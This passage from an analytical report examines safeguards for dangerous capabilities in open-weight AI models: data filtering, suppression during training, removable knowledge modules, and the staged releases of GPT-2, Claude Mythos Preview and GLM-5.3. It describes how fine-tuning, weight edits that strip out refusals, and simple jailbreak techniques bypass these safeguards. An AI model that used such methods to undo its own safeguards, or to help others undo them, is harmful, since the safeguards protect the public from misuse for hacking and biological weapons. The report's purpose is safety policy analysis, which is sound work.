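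The main test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version without visible options. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, although such tests could miss subtler losses from removing so many harmless documents.

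O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack, withstanding more than ten times as much training as models with defences added afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

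The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They suggest that obtaining good training data may be the real obstacle, because WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Much of that money paid for expertise that a lone novice would lack but a state programme would already have.

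### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without its summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the summary, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

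How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model, but Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for answers in their field better than novices do, and the same may hold for models. A filtered model may fail to find the right paper or to pick the more reliable of two conflicting methods. Casper and colleagues knew of no test that had compared models with and without the relevant knowledge on realistic tasks when both had search tools. The weakness helps legitimate users, because a vaccine laboratory can give a filtered model the documents it needs.

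Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but need no precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with harmful requests. Results for knowledge vary too. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why results differ.

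### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They filtered out medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and an article with one medical passage could keep the rest of its text. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

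The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model. This addresses the common worry that a model must know a dangerous subject to recognise requests about it.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned. Teaching it medicine afterwards is much cheaper, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER*. They also used medicine as the substitute subject, and they counted how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with a method that also suppresses the subject during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step on medical text in the wrong direction. In simplified form:

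θ ← θ + c·η·∇F(θ)

Here ∇F(θ) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the error on medical text fastest, and η is the ordinary step size. The factor c enlarges the step, by five times in most of the paper's models. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, it took to undo each method.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
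|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made recovery about 20 times harder than filtering alone did, and it barely changed the model's performance on general text. But the 2.09 million tokens needed for recovery are only 0.01% of the text the model had trained on, so an attacker could still undo the suppression with little training.

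These amounts are tiny compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. Their models were larger, and the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and style, which would not be enough to answer questions correctly. The choice of measure could explain part of the gap. A developer that reports only one measure may therefore mislead readers about how durable its safeguard is.

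Recovery was also cheap in models that predict protein sequences instead of language. Removing all viral proteins from the training data substantially weakened their performance on tasks involving viruses, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Fine-tuning on the excluded protein families restored it for less than $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size and could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

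Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether missing knowledge explains the durability of O'Brien's models. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers, much as 6 × 4 and 3 × 8 give the same product, but some sets change faster than others under further training. When they changed the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, it learned the missing subject almost as fast as the unfiltered model. The same kind of change to the unfiltered model made it slower than the filtered one. They also prove that the amount of information a model holds about a subject cannot, by itself, guarantee a minimum recovery time.

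Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may offer little or no resistance once one allows for this effect. Their evidence on O'Brien's models comes from three runs of 293 steps each, and they limit their conclusion to those runs. It is unknown whether the filtered model would keep an advantage over 10,000 steps. For now, a developer cannot treat a filtered training set as proof of resistance and has to attack the model to find out.

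### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces one model with fixed gaps. A developer that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public would have to train both. In July 2026 the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, presented a method that needs only one training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. The output of such a layer is:

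h_out = m₁·E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the large general part, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and the general part always stays on. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the general part learns from it only some of the time, at a rate the developer sets. Letting the general part learn more often improves the model's knowledge of virology but leaves more of that knowledge in the model after someone deletes the module.

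Roland and colleagues trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, an example of specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much computing power. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of unlearning. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the difference in ability between keeping a subject's module and deleting it grew with model size.

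Modules also helped when the training data was incompletely labelled, as most large text collections would be. With half the data unlabelled, GRAM's models predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model given 60% of the training, compared with 85% for filtered models. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had already found that a related method took as many fine-tuning steps to reverse as strict filtering.

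The method adds a way to repair a model during containment. If tests show that the model is too capable in virology, the developer can delete the virology module and publish the rest, as Roland and colleagues suggest for open-weight releases. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) similarly proposes a full model for authorised users and a reduced one for the public. But the developer must choose the removable subjects before training starts, and must protect the full version from theft for as long as it exists.

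In his July statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei named modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

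### Why hacking skill is harder to separate

Filters and modules both rely on sorting text by subject. This suits biology fairly well, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific facts in specialised papers. Results from the protein models support this view, since the models had to train on a viral family to predict its proteins well and did not readily generalise from other families. Separation by subject is still imperfect. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering and suppression raised the error on medical questions by 4.09, but also raised the error on biology questions, which they wanted to leave unchanged, by 0.59.

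Hacking depends more on a skill that models learn from ordinary programming. To find a flaw, someone reads a program's code, works out how it handles unexpected input, writes a short program to test the idea, and studies what went wrong, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. A model trained without any guides to breaking into computers could still work out many of the methods from ordinary code and manuals. Removing enough text to prevent this would probably make the model bad at programming. A user could also paste a published description of a flaw into the prompt, and a model that programs well could use it.

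OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss fits this explanation, because general weaknesses limited the model's hacking more than a lack of practice did. Making such a model better at ordinary work would probably also make it better at hacking, even if it never trained on an attack.

The argument is plausible, but none of these studies measured the difference directly. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. GRAM's result for cybersecurity looks encouraging, but that module was trained on research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could do badly on that test and still find flaws in code. Roland and colleagues, like Anthropic, warn that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. A developer that finds a dangerous hacking ability may therefore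 have to choose between withholding the weights and giving defenders a head start.

### Repairs before and after training

The most durable of these safeguards act while the model is learning, but a containment stage usually begins after training has finished. At that point a developer can still add refusals or try unlearning, but outsiders can quickly undo both. The developer would have to retrain the model from the beginning to filter its data. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may notice a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run. A filter that takes less than 1% of the training budget to apply beforehand can use up the whole budget again if it has to be fixed after training.

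The invented figures used earlier show how much a safeguard's timing can matter. Publishing at once has an expected value of zero, and a stage whose tests catch 60% of dangerous models raises it to 44. A filter that halved the chance of danger would raise it to 50 without a stage, and the two together would raise it to about 64. A perfect repair after the tests would add at most 1.2 to the value of the stage, because it only restores the benefit of the few dangerous models that the tests catch. The repair may still matter to the developer, which otherwise loses its whole investment in a blocked model and may be tempted to overrule the decision to block it.

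A filter is more likely to halve the danger in biology than in hacking. The developer has to choose what to remove before it knows whether the finished model would be dangerous without the filter, and legitimate researchers lose the removed knowledge too. Small trial models can help with the choice, since filtering had more effect on larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues. Neither team tested models with more than 5 billion weights, so it is a guess that the trend continues in models more than a hundred times larger.

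A developer could also test the model while it is still training. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression still worked when it began 60% of the way through training. In their model with 521 million weights, starting late made recovery 16 times as expensive as it was with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for suppression from the beginning, but it did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. All these models had trained on filtered data from the start, so the result does not show that late suppression could fix a large model trained on unfiltered data. It does suggest that testing partway through training could leave time for a repair that would be too late once training had finished.

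## What staged releases have achieved so far

Developers have tried staged release on models of very different strength. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps in 2019. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected defenders. In August 2026 Z.ai let customers use GLM-5.3 on its servers for two weeks before it published the weights. Each release can be assessed by what the developer held back, what anyone learned in the meantime, what changed because of it, and whether a bad result could have stopped the next step. This cannot show how much harm a stage prevented, because nobody can repeat the same release without the stage.

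### GPT-2

OpenAI published the smaller versions of GPT-2 while holding back the larger ones, then released the full version on 5 November 2019. In a comment to the NTIA on open weights, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had not known whether people would use the model for purposes such as writing phishing emails.

Four outside research groups studied the full model before its release. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the version with 355 million weights, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish. But most of the increase came between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and OpenAI reported the scores in November, more than two months after releasing the larger of the two.

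A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each. This was a reason not to publish the full model, although anyone could already try the same with the smaller versions.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this rate too low for the detector to be used without human judgement and other evidence. For example, suppose that one online post in 100 is machine-written and that the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 written by people. If a website deleted every flagged post, about five in six of the deleted posts would be ones written by people.

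On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Brown University students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They had followed OpenAI's published description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, withholding the full GPT-2 would have done little to keep such a model from anyone who wanted one. OpenAI had said it would weigh the likelihood of such a replication at each step, along with evidence of misuse, but it set no public threshold for stopping.

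OpenAI monitored online forums during the staged release and saw people discuss misuse, but it found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. OpenAI told the NTIA that the absence of significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full weights. That was a reasonable ground for the decision, but it is weak evidence that the stage worked, because OpenAI could have seen the same result if the model had been harmless from the start. OpenAI had already trained the full version by February, so the stage did not change the model. The stage did produce some measurements, a detector and an early example of outside researchers studying a model before its release.

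OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service. In the same comment, OpenAI says hosting allowed it and Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss, almost six years after GPT-2.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and let only the trusted organisations in Project Glasswing use the model. Thinking Machines recounts that, in Anthropic's tests, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser and had written working exploits without human guidance.

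Anthropic limited access because of this ability, so in this case a test result clearly stopped a wider release. The company expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to start before that happened. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, reports that the programme enabled defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

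Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. When Anthropic announced the model, it reported that more than 99% of the flaws found so far were still unpatched. Maintainers had had little time to patch them, so the figure does not show that the programme failed. But it does show that the number of flaws found cannot be used to measure how many have been repaired.

The restriction became part of how Anthropic sells its later models. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that by August the company was offering Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. This permanently divides users into two groups, whereas GPT-2's stages ended with everyone having the same files. It mainly disadvantages defenders outside the chosen group. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also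 have advanced defensive tools.

Anthropic never published Mythos Preview's weights, so the case shows what a head start can do but not what happens after publication. That head start has since ended. Fasano and colleagues conclude that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" and point to GLM-5.3, whose weights came out between four and five months after Anthropic's announcement.

Future head starts for defenders may be shorter. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a developer plans to give defenders six months, a competitor may release the weights of a similarly capable model before then.

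### From a discovered flaw to a repaired computer

Before users are safe from a vulnerability, the finder has to confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers, the maintainers have to write and test a patch, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives maintainers 90 days to release a patch. If they meet the deadline, it waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch.

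Organisations are often slow to install patches. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days from the release of a patch to repair half of the serious flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. About 8% of these flaws were still open after a year. Organisations have the most reason to repair these flaws quickly, so others may stay open longer.

These figures allow a rough comparison with Glasswing's head start. Suppose a member reported a flaw on 15 April and the maintainer took the full 90 days to patch it. The patch would arrive on 14 July, and about half of the affected systems would have it by 7 September, ten days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. For a flaw reported in mid-June, the patch might not have existed by then. Some software gets patched much faster. A browser that updates itself can protect many users within days, while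 a hospital may have to wait until it can safely switch a machine off.

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. Models make this cheaper. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, by giving it public information about a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model combined the two into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

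If attackers can do this routinely, an organisation that takes 55 days to install a patch is exposed for nearly all of that time. Early access to a strong model would not solve this problem for an organisation that already has more patches than it can install. Such an organisation would gain more from automatic updates, spare machines for testing patches, and staff who can work at short notice.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

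Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and made it available that day through its coding products and API, but kept the weights back for about two more weeks. The company wanted to test and strengthen its controls first because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but wrote on its model page that the model's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected". The gains all came from further training of GLM-5.2's base model.

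The company planned to share the model first with selected security partners and expand the group later. Only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions, under what the company called a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. His organisation later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so he is not entirely independent.

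Accounts of the release order differ. In that framework, Tse and colleagues describe vetted partners evaluating the model first, followed by broader access and the API, and then the weights. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was available through the coding products and API from the day of the announcement. Partners who began that day had a head start over people waiting to download the weights, but not over Z.ai's customers, whose requests passed through its safeguards.

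Z.ai published its own measurements of the model's hacking skill. The last column gives the scores it listed for Anthropic's strongest system.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming known flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Attack tasks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

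News reports attribute the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, but the model page lists them under Fable 5. Whichever version Z.ai meant, GLM-5.3 was about as good as the Anthropic model at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into attacks. Z.ai acknowledged this limit, according to the business news site KrASIA. But the improvement over GLM-5.2 was largest in the attack tests, which measure the more worrying ability.

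Z.ai also reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which its systems had found and experts had reviewed, and opened a public ledger to track them, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). It offered to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers. At launch, 53 of the findings, about 2%, were public, and the rest remained under embargo while the company notified the projects. The ledger's totals do not show how many repairs Z.ai brought about before it released the weights, because a published flaw may still lack a patch and an embargoed one may already have one.

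### What changed before the weights came out

Z.ai described three protections for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so the other two don't protect downloaded copies. The trusted-access programme doesn't restrict those copies either, so anyone who downloads the model can use its hacking skills without proving who they are. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people used or modified the published model.

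It is hard to tell what the two weeks added, because the model page gives scores for coding, general ability and hacking, but no refusal rates, no results from the security partners and no test of a maliciously fine-tuned version. OpenAI had at least published its attacks on gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines had published its conclusions about Inkling. GLM-5.3's hacking scores on the page after the release are identical to those Z.ai announced on 14 August, so either the company did not reduce the model's hacking ability or it did not retest the published version.

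Nothing Z.ai published shows that a result could have stopped the release. The company gave an approximate release date before the assessments were complete and then met it exactly. It may have had a private condition for stopping, but outsiders cannot check it. In November, more than two months after the weights were released, Tse and colleagues proposed a public rule. It would suspend a release whenever a model crosses a "red line" in an area such as hacking or biology, and permit a restricted or staged release when the risk is tolerable with safeguards. Their framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of staging, but its account of the model gives no risk zone or test results.

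The staged release also did not cover a related model. Z.ai published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash while those of the larger model were still due, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in the newsletter The Batch. GLM-5.3-Flash later built the Chrome exploit for $20.40. A developer that stages only its largest model can therefore release part of the same ability early through a smaller one.

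The two-week delay caused little loss, mainly to people who needed to run or alter the model themselves, because anyone willing to use Z.ai's service had access from the first day. By the earlier formula, a stage that costs users so little needs to prevent only a little harm to be worthwhile. It may have done so if partners fixed important flaws or learned to recognise attacks by the model, but Z.ai has not published a count of such results.

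### What outsiders found afterwards

The best evidence about GLM-5.3's safeguards comes from tests done after its release. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, and the altered model still did most of its ordinary tasks.

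Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent results matter. The security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. It refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Its performance on the attacks was the strongest Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

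Government testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 is strong at hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models. In line with Z.ai's own scores, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

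Anthropic and Z.ai report very different numbers for ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Anthropic counted only complete attacks and recorded 50 successes by the model in 410 attempts, or 12%, compared with 56 successes by Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance. Z.ai's 54.4% is an average that also gives credit for steps completed on the way to an attack. Both results can be right, but reading 54.4% as the share of attacks that succeed would greatly overestimate the model's ability.

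The high score for discovering flaws may partly reflect memory. In a separate test of finding vulnerabilities in open-source code, Irregular found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. A model that has memorized a well-known program, and perhaps its flaw, may be worse at examining an unfamiliar one. CyberGym also uses known flaws, so its scores may have the same problem. But memory can't explain every result, because Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in wireless and graphics drivers.

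These assessments took longer than Z.ai's stage. CAISI published on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released, Anthropic on 29 September, after 32 days, and the Japanese institute on 30 October, after 63. Testers may have started before the release, using the hosted model, in which case the assessments took even longer. A preliminary check can be faster. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 while the release of its weights was still pending, as their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows. But a developer that wants several independent teams to attack the safeguards, and time to act on their findings, should plan for a month or two.

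Reports of actual misuse are less alarming than the tests. Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed in his newsletter that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than five weeks after its release. He regards this as a reason not to ban open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, which one might draw from the August warning by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

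The absence of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. Z.ai cannot see private use, and investigators who find attack code on a victim's computer may be unable to tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Criminals may also need much longer than five weeks to build tools around a new model. The misuse record therefore does not show whether the two-week stage worked.

### Whether delay buys preparation

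Several writers defend delay without expecting it to keep dangerous abilities from attackers forever. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that an ability only the leading developers have today will become cheap enough for many others, and that stopping this spread would take intrusive control over computing. She proposes using the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for its spread.

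*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such preparation could include. Society can make harmful use less likely, stop it from causing damage, or limit the consequences of the damage. Against hacking, for example, the police could pursue people who sell attack services, companies could patch their systems, and hospitals could keep backups of their records that an intruder cannot reach. The backups help whichever model the attacker uses, including stronger models released later.

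OpenAI argued in its 2024 comment that if tests showed a model posed severe risks, its developer could warn those who run essential services, or limit access to the model, to create "both time and motivation" for defence. The company compared this to responsible disclosure, in which researchers keep a software flaw secret until the software's maintainers have had time to fix it.

Under responsible disclosure, a researcher tells one maintainer about one flaw, and the maintainer knows what to repair and by when. A developer that announces a dangerous model warns thousands of organisations about flaws that nobody has found yet. None of these organisations has a deadline, and each may assume that another will do the work. Glasswing came closer to responsible disclosure than Z.ai's public announcement did, because Glasswing's members could search for particular flaws and report them.

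Delaying a release helps only if people use the extra time, and GPT-2 is a discouraging example. In 2019, OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, the company released a new public detector that caught only 26% of machine-written text in OpenAI's own tests. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. More than three years had passed since the last step of GPT-2's release, and text generators had improved faster than detectors. The defence developed during the earlier delay worked against GPT-2 but didn't carry over to its successors.

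Tse and colleagues accept the same condition for open weights in general. Defenders can adapt published models to their own systems, but this lowers the overall risk only if defences spread faster than models improve and reach attackers. Preparation therefore has to suit the length of the head start. The table compares the two recent head starts with the time various defences have needed.

| What has to happen | Time needed | Within GLM-5.3's two weeks | Within Glasswing's four to five months |
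|---|---|---|---|
| A browser updates itself | Days to weeks | Often | Yes |
| A maintainer repairs a reported flaw | Up to 90 days under Project Zero's rule | Sometimes | Usually, if the report comes early |
| Organisations install half of their urgent patches | About 55 days after the patch | No | Only if the patch comes early |
| The first people receive a new vaccine | About 11 months for Covid-19 | No | No |
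| More than half of the world's people receive a dose | Nearly two years for Covid-19 | No | No |

Commey's formula for a head start gives a similar result. The illustrative rates used earlier assume that defenders need about five months on average and attackers a year. At those rates, a typical defender has about a 9% chance of being protected in time after two weeks and about 52% after four and a half months. Both figures assume that the defender receives the model on the first day, but most of those who must install patches received neither model early and depended on someone else to find and repair the flaws.

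CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Even this target is seven times as long as GLM-5.3's stage, and it doesn't include the time needed to vaccinate a population.

OpenAI's comment points to other defences against biological threats, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences and improving health services' ability to detect new outbreaks. Neither requires advance access to a particular model, so governments could begin long before a developer has a dangerous model to hold back. Governments can also abandon these measures before completing them. The comment cited screening rules called for in a US executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and a further order that May called for a revised screening framework.

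## When other developers release comparable models

A developer that holds back its weights prevents little harm if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2, two students published a model of the same size. Many companies can now release a comparable model while a competitor withholds its own. The value of each containment stage therefore depends on what else people could use during it.

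### What marginal risk compares

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it for open-weight models as the extent to which they increase society's risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search. As a formula:

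marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(baseline)

R is the expected harm from one kind of misuse, and the baseline is the situation without the release. The harm that a release adds depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a type of fraud would cost its victims $130 million a year after a release. Without the release, it would cost $80 million if criminals had no AI, $100 million if they had only hosted models, and $127 million if they also had the open-weight models already published. Measured against these baselines, the release adds $50 million, $30 million and $3 million a year, respectively.

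Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the risk that open-weight models add. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk that exists without open-weight models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the remaining uncertainties. For fraudulent emails, for example, the assessor would check whether spam filters already stop machine-written messages as well as they stop human ones. When the baseline is a hosted version of the same model, the assessor also has to check how well the host's safeguards work, because a closed model is not automatically safe.

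They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their own preliminary analysis found that the marginal risk from open-weight models was low for discovering software flaws but considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent. People could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and many such generators ran on a phone or laptop.

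The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have made both assumptions much less reliable, so any finding of low marginal risk should include the date of the assessment as well as the baseline.

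### What remains of the stage's value

In the earlier example, a stage whose tests catch 60% of dangerous models was worth 44 units. Now suppose a rival's equivalent model would cause 90% of the harm anyway and supply 90% of the benefit, including 90% of the use that people lose during the delay. Every term in the calculation shrinks to a tenth, so the stage is worth 4.4 units.

Staff, outside testers and secured machines cost the same whatever rivals do. If they cost 3 units, the stage still has a net value of 1.4. If they cost 6, its net value is −1.6, compared with 38 without the rival. At that cost, the stage is not worthwhile if more than about 86% of the harm and benefit would arise anyway.

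Attackers and ordinary users may not find substitutes equally easily. The table shows the results when the shares differ, before subtracting the cost of running the stage.

| Harm that would arise anyway | Benefit that others would supply anyway | Value of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 50% | −2 |
| 50% | 90% | 28.4 |

The third row could describe a country where criminals already use a rival's open-weight model but hospitals are not allowed to buy or run it. The fourth could describe a rival that offers an equally capable model only as a hosted service with strong safeguards. Most lawful users would then have a substitute but many attackers would not, so the stage would keep most of its value.

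Lawful users can find substitutes quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the US order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 offered coding abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost.

### How far open-weight models lag

How long a developer has before others catch up also affects the calculation. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

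A lag in months is less precise than it sounds because the scores behind it are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6 (uncertainty range 148 to 159). GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2 (155 to 166). The ranges overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 6.6 points.

Later measurements vary with the model and the subject. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model's score and the first open-weight model to match it. On 3 December 2026 he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. For hacking, UK AISI's figure of four to seven months may be slightly too high, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on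 cyber*, Barry reports Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

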